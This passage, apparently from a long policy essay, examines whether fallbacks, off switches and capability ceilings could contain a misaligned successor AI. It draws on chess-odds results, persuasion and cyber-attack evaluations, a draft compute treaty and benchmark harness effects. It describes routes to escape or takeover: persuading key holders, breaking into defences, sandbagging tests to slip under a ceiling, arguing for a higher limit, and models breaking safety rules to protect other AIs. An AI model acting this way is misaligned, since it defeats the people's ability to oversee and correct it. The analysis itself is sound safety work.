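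It matters a lot which assumption is wrong. Suppose instead that the 20% is the chance of a flaw in the whole method of building successors. Then either every successor fails or none does.

| What causes failures | Risk over five successors with no fallback | Risk with a fallback that recovers 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 67% | 27% |
| One shared flaw, which nobody ever fixes | 20% | 17% |
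| One shared flaw, which people fix after the first recovery | 20% | 6% |

When successive AIs share a flaw, a fallback is of little use to people who build the same thing again. If they find out what went wrong and fix it, the fallback cuts the risk by more than two-thirds. So a government that plans a fallback should also plan how to examine the failed AI and be willing to delay the next one.

If the tries never stopped, a constant risk per try would make disaster practically certain. Another commenter on the post points out that, for independent tries, the risk would have to shrink faster than 1/n to avoid this, where n is the number of the try. If the risk is 1/2 on the first try, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third, and so on, the chance of surviving 99 tries is 1%. If the risks are the squares of those fractions (1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and so on), the chance of surviving forever is 50%. After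 the first handover, the AI in charge might well make most of the later tries itself, so people's safety would depend on whether it was good at building safe successors.

### What makes a try critical

A fallback gives people another chance only if it survives the failure. Yudkowsky's example is Viking 1, which landed on Mars in the 1970s. Its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, they sent an update to help its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and they never regained contact. A successor AI that managed the communications its off switch relied on could break the switch in a similar way, even by accident.

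Carlsmith makes the related point that anyone who relies on the claim that an AI could not cause a disaster even if it tried is making a critical try with respect to that claim. Relying on a fallback is also a critical try. But with a fallback, the powers need only the successor to be aligned or the fallback to work, which is easier to satisfy than needing alignment alone. That advantage would disappear if having a fallback made them careless. In the example above, a successor with a 67% failure rate and the fallback would be as dangerous as one with a 20% failure rate and no fallback.

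One commenter on Yudkowsky's post observes that a takeover would also be a first critical try for the AI. It would never have attempted one before, and it could not fully rehearse against its opponents. Both sides in a war may get only one attempt, and the winner only has to do less badly than the loser. This is a good reason to think that even a very capable AI might fail. But the AI has the advantage of choosing when to begin. The same commenter also suspects that a failed takeover might teach people too little to prevent the next one.

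Whether a try is critical therefore depends partly on whether a fallback would work. If people could switch off a misaligned successor and go back to earlier systems, deploying it would not be a critical try. It is therefore circular to argue that fallbacks must fail because humanity gets only one chance, or that humanity will get many chances because a fallback will work each time. Anyone who claims that deploying the successor would be a critical try has to show, rather than assume, that the AI could defeat whatever people had prepared. Whether it could depends on how much power its intelligence would give it.

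## How much power does superior intelligence give?

When the powers switch on a successor AI, people would still own most of the physical world, including the factories, the weapons and the power stations. A misaligned successor would start with few resources and would have to win mostly by skill. Yudkowsky thinks skill would be enough. Others think intelligence would reach its limits before it could win, and that people could base safeguards on those limits. Chess gives the best measurements of how far skill can make up for a shortage of material. Several results from 2026 also show how well current AI systems can persuade people, make forecasts and break into computers.

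### Chess at odds

A strong chess player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting without a piece. No human can now compete with the best engines on level terms, so the volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, a free engine, have built versions of it that specialise in playing with missing pieces. The table gives some of their results.

| What Leela gave up | Time for each player | Opponents | Leela's result |
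|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 10 minutes plus 5 seconds a move at first, then faster | Awonder Liang, a grandmaster | Won 6, drew 7, lost 1 |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | Won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
| A rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players, average rating 2166 | Won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| Two knights | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | Weaker players, several of them children | Won 1, drew 3, lost 1 |
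| A queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 at fast chess | Lost by 14 points to 20 |

The games with 90 minutes a side come from a November 2025 match at a Jerusalem chess club (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, 2025). Leela moved at the speed of fast chess throughout and ran on two home computers, one of which played up to twelve games at once.

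Chess ratings predict scores. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so a lead of 200 points is worth about 76% and a lead of 600 points about 97%. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the bots, estimates that in slow chess an even match against Leela without a rook takes a rating of about 2400, which is the level of an International Master. Without a knight the figure is about 2600, a strong grandmaster. Without two knights he suspects it is nearer 2000, which many club players reach. Skill makes up for a surprising amount of material, then, but there is a handicap at which a good amateur can hold his own against a machine that would crush the world champion on level terms.

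Time matters almost as much as material. Leela without a rook performed at a rating of 2909 against top grandmasters in fast games, but at only 2321 in the slower games in Jerusalem. Kaufman estimates that the longer time limit is worth about 600 points, enough to turn an expected score of 3% into an even match. Liang's match in December 2024 fits this. It began at ten minutes a side, according to *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), a forum thread. The score in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) implies that all six of Liang's losses came in the ten games at three minutes plus two seconds a move. He won one of the four slower games and drew the other three. Joel Benjamin, a lower-rated grandmaster, then took knight odds at a slow time limit and narrowly won, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

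The humans who beat Leela in Jerusalem tended to do so by simplifying, steering for endgames with few pieces, where their extra material decided the game. Leela won by keeping the board so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something. No player there who started a rook up won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by a stronger engine, and some players lost with 92%.

Practice helped too. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge, despite a losing record on his first day. He credited his many earlier games against a version that gives up its queen for nothing. People facing a misaligned successor would probably not get the chance to lose at first and recover.

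### What the chess games leave out

Some differences between chess and a real conflict favour the AI. Leela can't invent a new piece because the rules of chess are fixed, but a superintelligence might invent a new weapon. Chess players see the whole board and know that they are playing, while people facing a treacherous turn would not know that a conflict had started. Chess players also have to take turns, whereas a real AI could make a thousand moves before people had met to agree on a response.

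Other differences favour people. Leela's human opponents can only make legal chess moves, but a government facing a misaligned AI could cut off its electricity. Leela's skill at giving odds also depends on specialised training, and a successor AI could not rehearse a takeover in the same way. Leela became much better at knight odds when its developers gave it a network built for the purpose, and by December 2025 its versions had played over a million games against humans.

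The comparison is probably most misleading about the starting position. Leela has to win its missing material back by force, whereas a patient successor AI could wait while it was given more infrastructure under the settlement, until it was no longer behind. The chess results therefore apply best to an AI that moves early, and to powers that hand over little infrastructure.

### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

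Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that people should plan for a superintelligence as security engineers plan for any other attacker. These engineers start with "primitives", building blocks based on mathematics or physics, and combine them using "protocols". They add working practices that keep the system usable, and they write a "threat model" that specifies exactly what the attacker can do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest that some primitives would hold no matter how capable the attacker in the threat model is. In their example of the secret message, the one-time pad still works against an AI that can invent new physics.

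Most safeguards are weaker than a one-time pad, but Vermeer and Heitzenrater's argument does not depend on perfect safeguards. Getting past each layer would take the AI time, computing power or energy, and would give people another chance to notice.

Critics reply that attackers no cleverer than the defenders have already beaten several of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose control computers had no connection to the internet. A Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, can't stop a person from carrying a message out. Good encryption doesn't help if someone gives away the password, and a narrow data link doesn't help if the AI needs to send only a few words. The critics add that RAND expects defenders to re-examine their security repeatedly, which could take years they may not have.

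RAND's answer to most of these objections is that winning over several people is uncertain and risks exposure. That is a fair answer to the password and cage examples, though it depends on how persuasive the AI is. RAND has less of an answer to the complaint about time.

The critics' other, more serious objection is that a superintelligence might invent technology the defenders had not imagined, just as nobody who designed a fortress in 1850 had imagined an atomic bomb. The objection does not apply to the one-time pad, because its guarantee holds whatever machines the attacker has. But the guarantee covers only what an intercepted message reveals, and does not stop the AI from jamming the link or building a weapon that makes the message irrelevant. No comparable proof covers everything people would need to defend.

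Physics also limits prediction. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that in a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny uncertainties grow until they swamp the forecast, and that quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the start. If an error doubles every d days, a forecast whose initial error is e₀ stays within a tolerance E for

d · log₂(E / e₀) days

If the errors in a forecast double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend it by only about ten days. No intelligence could carry out a plan that depended on a long chain of exact predictions, but few good plans depend on one. Leela cannot foresee the course of a whole game, and it wins by responding better than its opponent to whatever happens.

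A related argument for limits on a superintelligence comes from complexity theory. The work needed to solve many problems grows so steeply with their size that, on the usual assumptions, no computer could solve every large case. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects that this ignores extra resources and the large rewards that a small advantage can bring. *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that such results concern methods that must work on every case, and don't show whether an AI could solve the particular case it faces. The halting-problem proof has much the same weakness. Defenders can't fully rely on these results either, since an encryption scheme that is hard to break in general might have a flaw that only a superintelligence would find. One-time pads avoid this problem because their security doesn't depend on a calculation being difficult.

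### Is there a low ceiling on persuasion?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the picture of it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They argue that human power has come mostly from tools, not raw intelligence. They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, a successor AI could not easily persuade the officials who control an off switch not to use it. A later critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says that events have already falsified these predictions or soon will.

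The best evidence on persuasion comes from four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first three, people rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation, typically of about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The table gives the effect in points, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

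| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them were coached by practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

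So if persuasion has a ceiling, it is above the level of the best humans, at least in text. But the AI seems to have won by writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words a message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An official who may need to shut down a successor could receive its messages only under the same limits. That would remove the advantage present systems have, but a superintelligence might be persuasive for some other reason.

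The effects also faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. This is somewhat reassuring about mass opinion, but it offers little reassurance about a single decision, since an AI that wanted an official to delay a shutdown might need to persuade him only briefly. People could also hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false, which is worrying.

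None of this quite refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is barely against anyone's interests, and the participants were volunteers, not guards who had been warned to expect manipulation. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of humans. Suppose, generously to the AI, that it could win over a key holder just as easily, and that three key holders had to agree independently. It would then succeed about 11% of the time (0.48³). If it could try again with no penalty, it would have a better than even chance of succeeding within six attempts. RAND's safeguard therefore relies heavily on people noticing the first attempt and responding to it. The calculation also assumes that an argument that works on one key holder is no more likely to work on the next, which could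 easily be wrong.

### Forecasting

AI forecasters improved faster than the people who track them expected. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

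Parity here means that the institute found no statistically significant difference between the two, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the AI forecasting firms. He describes the tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not do much better than trained people, so they may still be right. But their prediction looks much less safe than it did in 2025, because AI has caught up and nothing suggests that it has stopped improving.

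It is unclear how much forecasting can improve. A 2015 study found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. This fivefold difference in range makes a very low limit seem unlikely, although chaos must impose some limit.

An AI planning a takeover would also need to forecast how governments would respond to the different actions it might take, which is harder than forecasting what will happen anyway. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. Experts thought in late 2026 that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions and would catch up gradually. The weakness is real for now, but people shouldn't count on a superintelligence having it.

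### Breaking into computers

The evidence for a low ceiling on the power intelligence gives is weakest in computer security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May, a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3.

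Those networks had no active defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI then built a better-protected network called Zero Energy, without deliberately including a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months designing and building the test, and models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

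The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, some of the usual protections were missing, nobody was watching the network, and a mistake in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. It found GPT-6 Astra much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting software flaws, with an average success rate of 100% against 85%, but hardly better at avoiding detection, with 52% against 51%.

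That last comparison modestly supports RAND, whose safeguards are meant to expose an attacker even when they fail to stop it. But it covers only two models, neither anywhere near superintelligent. AISI regards its results as a lower bound on capability, and its tests have become obsolete within months. This strong upward trend makes it risky to rely on a fallback that works only if the successor can't break into well-protected software.

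### Where more intelligence stops paying

Greater intelligence probably continues to give an advantage in software and research. Large programs contain many flaws, and an attacker needs only one that the defender missed. Research is even more open-ended, although better thinking can only partly shorten the time that experiments and factories take. An off switch that sends a command through software depends on the successor losing in a domain like these, as does a reserve AI meant to outwit the successor, unless the reserve AI is nearly as capable.

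Superior intelligence gives an intermediate amount of power in persuasion and forecasting. AI has surpassed the best humans at text-based persuasion and matched them at ordinary forecasts, but people can stop listening to it and the world remains partly unpredictable. A fallback that relies on officials resisting the AI might work if the AI must fool several of them, they hear little from it, and they act on its first suspicious approach.

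Greater intelligence stops helping when a task requires matter or energy that the AI doesn't have, or information that never reaches it. A computer can't run without electricity, however good its program is. An AI can't alter paper records in a vault unless something does it on the AI's behalf, and it can't read a message encrypted with a one-time pad that people have kept secret. The fallbacks that rely on these limits are therefore crude ones, such as cutting power lines by hand, storing seed and tools, and using one-time pads so that two governments can agree on a shutdown without the AI learning what they agreed.

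Even these limits protect people only while the AI lacks the relevant resource. The fallback is lost if the settlement lets the successor build its own power stations or puts its robots in charge of the vault.

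## Could the successor be held below a capability ceiling?

Intelligence may have natural limits, but nobody knows whether they are low enough to protect people. The powers could instead impose a capability ceiling by designing the successor AI to be strong enough to enforce the settlement but too weak to defeat the fallbacks they had kept. If the ceiling held, the successor would never gain a decisive strategic advantage, however long it waited, and the most important premise of the case against fallbacks would be false.

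### The two bounds

A ceiling would have to leave the successor capable enough to catch and stop a great power that breaks the settlement, but not capable enough to overpower both powers and their fallbacks. These tasks need much the same skills. To close a hidden datacentre, the AI must see through a government's deception and then get past its security forces, which may have AI of their own. A system that can do this to either government might be able to do it to both. If so, no level of capability would be both useful and safe.

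A crude model shows when this happens. Suppose strength is a single quantity that adds up. Each power keeps strength r after the settlement, a cheat can secretly build a further h, the fallbacks are worth f, and the successor has strength s. If one power cheats, the other sides with the successor, so enforcement works when s + r > r + h, which means s > h. The successor can't take over while s < 2r + f. A safe level therefore exists only if

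h < 2r + f

With r = 1, h = 0.5 and f = 0.2, the successor can have any strength between 0.5 and 2.2. But if the powers disarm until r = 0.1, its strength must be above 0.5 to enforce the settlement and below 0.4 to be safe, which is impossible.

Real strength isn't a single number, and the loyal power might hesitate to help. Still, the model suggests that no ceiling is safe if the powers give up most of their own forces and computers. The successor would also need a strength of more than 2(r + h) to hold both governments to the settlement when both want to leave. That is above the upper bound unless the fallbacks are worth more than 2h, so a ceiling suits only a settlement that the two governments can end together.

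The lower bound also depends on how strong a cheater could become. A government that had secretly kept its old superintelligent AI might have a very large h, so a low ceiling on the successor would require a low ceiling on every other AI.

The powers could lower the minimum capability the successor needs by having it only inspect and leaving enforcement to governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency works this way, inspecting nuclear sites without an army. But peace would then depend on each government's willingness to act against the other, and the powers would be building a successor partly to escape that dependence.

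### Ways to set a ceiling

The main proposals restrict different things, and each has its own weakness.

| Method | What it restricts | What inspectors could check | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | The calculations that go into creating the AI | The number of chips and how operators use them | Better algorithms |
| Limit on running compute | The number and speed of the AI's copies | Chips and electricity use | More efficient software, or hidden chips |
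| Narrow task design | The range of skills the AI learns | Training data, and tests of other skills | Skills that carry over to new tasks |
| Prediction without action | The AI's pursuit of outcomes | The training method, and what the AI's outputs control | Software that turns predictions into actions |
| Ban on self-improvement | Changes to the AI and research on its replacement | Whether its weights have changed | Better software around the same weights |

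Engineers measure compute, or computing power, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic steps of arithmetic. Inspectors can count chips without understanding how the AI thinks, and the AI can't fool them by pretending to be less capable. Limiting the compute available to run the AI would also help with Karnofsky's worry about hundreds of millions of human-level copies, because halving the number of chips roughly halves the number of copies. It would do less against a single copy capable enough to be dangerous alone.

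A narrow successor would be designed to excel at a few jobs and be poor at the rest. An AI that only compared satellite images with electricity records might find hidden datacentres without learning how to manipulate a minister. The powers could divide much of the inspection work among several such systems. But somebody also has to judge whether a government has cheated and choose a response that will stop it without starting a war. This takes a broad understanding of strategy and people, which a takeover would also require.

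*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a different kind of limit, a "Scientist AI" that would predict and explain but have no goals to pursue in the world. It could help researchers or serve as a guardrail on AIs that do act. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent trying to install a software patch. The predictor would first estimate the likely consequences, and other controls could then block the patch if the risk were too high. *AI Safety* also suggests that AIs trained to imitate human writing may pick up human drives, which could explain why some break safety rules to protect other AIs. Scientist AI is meant to avoid imitating such drives. This matters because a guardrail that had them might protect the successor instead of restraining it.

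The hope is that a predictor will have no reason to steer events if its training never rewards it for what its predictions cause. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) makes this precise. If J is the score that training tries to improve, and Q is the predictor, then training has the required property, called consequence-invariance, when

J(Q) = J(σQ)

for every permitted shuffling σ of the consequences. From this starting point the paper derives a bound on the probability of harm from a predictor with a guardrail. The bound also needs an assumption that training does not make dangerous predictors much more common than they were among the initial candidates. Consequence-invariance makes this assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

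This method limits what the AI tries to do, but not how intelligent it can be. However, a predictor can't enforce a treaty by itself. If officials had to act on every prediction, enforcement might be too slow, and if another AI acted on them, the powers would need a ceiling for that AI too. A good predictor is also fairly easy to turn into an agent. A short program could use it to find which of a thousand actions would most probably bring about some result, carry out that action, and repeat. Inspectors would therefore have to check both the predictor and everything connected to it.

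A ban on self-improvement would stop the successor from retraining itself or designing a replacement. Retraining is easy to check for. Both governments could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the AI's weights on the day they switched it on, and later compare it with the running system's fingerprint, using equipment the AI did not control. Any change to the weights would almost certainly change the fingerprint. But an AI can improve without new weights if someone gives it better tools, a better memory or more time to think. And a successor that enforced a worldwide ban on AI research would have to recognise the forbidden discoveries, so it would probably know more than anyone about how to build a stronger AI.

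### A draft agreement

The most detailed plan for checking limits of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is meant to stop anyone from building a superintelligence until they can do so safely, which could take decades. It would not create a joint successor. A body run by people would administer the treaty, and the United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council.

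| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training an AI | 10²² FLOP | Inspectors from both countries must approve any larger run in writing |
| Further training of an AI that predates the treaty | 10²³ FLOP | A ban on anything larger |
| Training an AI | 10²⁴ FLOP | A ban on anything larger |
| Keeping chips at an undeclared site | The equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips | A ban on any larger cluster |

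Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴, so breaking that limit with a small secret cluster would be slow. The limit is strict, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict a new AI's capabilities before training it.

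Governments would have 120 days to move larger clusters into declared sites. Inspectors there could install tamper-proof cameras, measure heat and electricity, and rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If inspectors could no longer tell what the chips were doing, the operators would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find an undeclared site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers might help uncover the small sites.

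The draft treaty's surprise inspections are weak because the Executive Council must approve each one unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other country would still have its spies, and the treaty would permit it to use sabotage or even military force as a last resort. That threat may deter cheating, but it would be dangerous to attack a warehouse because inspectors could not check it.

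Two governments that wanted a joint successor could perhaps use the draft treaty's provision for exceptions, which allows supervised training above the main limit for purposes the administrators consider safe. The treaty would give them a detailed system for capping everyone else, but much less help with the successor itself. It aims to stop progress before any AI can do great harm merely by running, as a superintelligent successor could. Scher and colleagues say that controls on training would no longer be enough once such an AI existed.

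### How a fixed limit erodes

A compute limit gets weaker as algorithms improve, even if nobody breaks it, because developers can do more with the same number of calculations. Researchers describe this as growth in effective compute, the amount of compute that older algorithms would have needed for the same result. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, after t years a fixed limit allows gᵗ times as much as it did at first.

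Scher and colleagues use a rate of 3× per year, from earlier work by Ho. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale and got a central estimate of 6× per year. The estimate was 9× per year when the analysis included only the models with the most efficient algorithms for their time.

| Years under a fixed limit | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 9 times a year |
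|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 | 81 |
| 3 | 27 | 216 | 729 |
| 5 | 243 | 7,776 | 59,049 |

These rates are very uncertain. The estimate of 6 has a range of 1 to 50. A rate of 1 would mean no erosion, while a rate of 50 would multiply effective compute by 125,000 in three years. The estimate of 9 has a range of 3 to 40. To separate better algorithms from bigger computers, Ho and colleagues had to work out how much extra compute improves capability when the algorithms stay the same. They had enough data for only three model families, all made by Meta, which gave central rates of 5, 4 and 20. They are suspicious of the 20 but had no strong reason to leave it out.

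To offset three years of erosion, the draft treaty's administrators would have to cut its 10²⁴ FLOP limit to about 3.7 × 10²² at the slower rate, or 4.6 × 10²¹ at the faster one. The second figure is below the level at which inspections start. The secret cluster of sixteen chips, which at first needed two years to reach the limit, could by then reach its equivalent in 27 days at the slower rate or three and a half days at the faster one.

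Scher and colleagues respond by restricting the research itself. Their treaty would ban work that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and allow monitored training runs to use only approved techniques. They think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview many of them and place auditors in their workplaces. A ban that slowed progress without stopping it would still be worth a lot. If the limit starts at a factor of B below the dangerous level, the safety margin lasts for

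log B / log g years

A hundredfold margin lasts about 4.2 years if effective compute triples each year and 2.6 years if it grows sixfold, but 25 years if a ban cuts growth to 20% a year.

Progress can also come in large jumps, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A discovery like that would reduce a hundredfold margin to about fourteenfold at once, possibly without warning. The ban also relies on watching a small number of human experts. A successor AI that could do the same research in any of its copies would be much harder to watch.

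Limits on compute still slow AI progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, where the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is roughly that size. They estimate that better algorithms would add around 0.3 units a year even if training compute stopped growing. On those figures, freezing compute would remove almost half of the progress. The plausible range for the algorithmic contribution is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the share removed could be much larger or quite small.

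### One model, two scores

A ceiling on capability itself wouldn't erode, because it would apply however efficiently the developers had built the AI. But inspectors would have to measure capability, which is hard even when the AI isn't trying to mislead them.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by experiment, and people can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for the model.

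Part of this gap arises because the best runs with each harness used different amounts of reasoning. But the harness made a large difference at every setting. With the maximum amount of reasoning, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. Even with no reasoning effort, the model still scored 96.7% in the developer's harness. The higher overall score also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

The explanation is mostly memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every move in the official harness and had to work out the game again. It also lost access to its earliest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise the record instead, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious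 interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra suggest the same explanation.

These are only puzzle games, and a high score doesn't mean that a model could overpower anyone. But if a treaty had set its ceiling at 80% on this test, Astra would have complied in one harness and broken the treaty in the other, with identical weights and an identical fingerprint. A test shows what an AI can do with a particular set of tools, but the powers need to know what it could do with the best tools anyone might give it or it might make for itself. They could leave a margin for this, but they would have to guess how wide it should be.

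People also misread scores. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison. An official who relied on that comparison would have greatly overestimated how much the newer model had improved.

Combining many tests helps somewhat. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to check whether their scale would reveal a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress. The scale detected the doubling within two or three months under realistic conditions, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which progress had not accelerated. The method depends on a steady supply of new models to compare, and there would be far fewer in a world with one successor AI.

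All of this assumes that the AI does its best. In laboratory experiments, current models have deliberately scored below their ability. Sometimes researchers had told or trained them to do so, and sometimes the models had only learned from the materials they were given that a high score would lead to unwelcome retraining. The situations were contrived and researchers often noticed the deception, but the experiments still show that a low score may reflect a choice rather than a limit, and a misaligned successor would have a strong reason to underperform.

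A capability ceiling would even encourage an AI to hide its abilities. The developers would reject any candidate that scored too high, so a strong AI that pretended to be weak would pass along with the truly weak ones. Christiano's point that training weeds out AIs that hold back is a good one for ordinary AI development, but a ceiling partly selects for holding back.

Inspectors therefore have two imperfect kinds of evidence. The AI's use of chips and electricity is hard for it to fake but becomes a weaker guide to its capability each year. Tests measure capability more directly, but an AI can fail them on purpose. The safest rule would require both and treat a successor as over the ceiling if either measure put it there. That would catch more violations but also reject some harmless successors.

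### Who would keep the ceiling down?

Suppose the ceiling works for five years and the successor behaves well. Both governments can see what a stronger version might do for medicine or economic growth. They may also fear that someone outside the settlement is building an AI with no ceiling. Scher and colleagues expect a similar temptation under their own treaty, where leaders might come to weigh the risk of a secret superintelligence project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

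A settlement can do a fair amount to stop one government from raising the ceiling alone. The draft treaty requires every Council member's consent for a lasting change to its thresholds, so either power can veto a higher limit, but also a lower one. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. If the two governments disagreed, the threshold would stay the same while better algorithms raised the real ceiling every year. It would be safer to make the limit fall automatically, perhaps by two-thirds a year, unless both governments voted to hold it, so that a deadlock would make the ceiling stricter.

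No settlement of this kind could stop both governments from raising the ceiling together. An enforcer able to defy both would have to be stronger than both, and the ceiling exists to prevent anything from being that strong. The settlement could at most slow the change. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough to attempt a superintelligence. Their treaty keeps the chips because they are useful. The two governments would have the same reason to keep them, and would also need some to run the successor.

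The successor might also ask for a higher ceiling. Without a fight, a misaligned AI just below the limit could do excellent work, report truthfully that it could do more with better hardware, and leave the two governments to conclude that they should raise the limit. AI already out-argues expert human persuaders in text, and this case would be easier to make than most because much of it would be true. Voting to raise the ceiling would also weaken another of the governments' fallbacks, because the ceiling keeps the gap between the successor and any reserve AI from growing.

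## Could misalignment be found early enough to act?

If the successor AI gets past its capability ceiling, or never had one, people might still stop it by finding its misalignment while some fallback would work. They would then have to agree on a response and carry it out. They succeed only if

d + a + x < W

where d is the time people take to recognise the first detectable sign of misalignment, a is the time they take to agree, x is the time they take to act, and W is the length of the detection window, which opens with that sign.

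All the delays before anyone acts count against the same limited time, so a monitor that raises the alarm within a minute achieves nothing if two governments then argue for too long.

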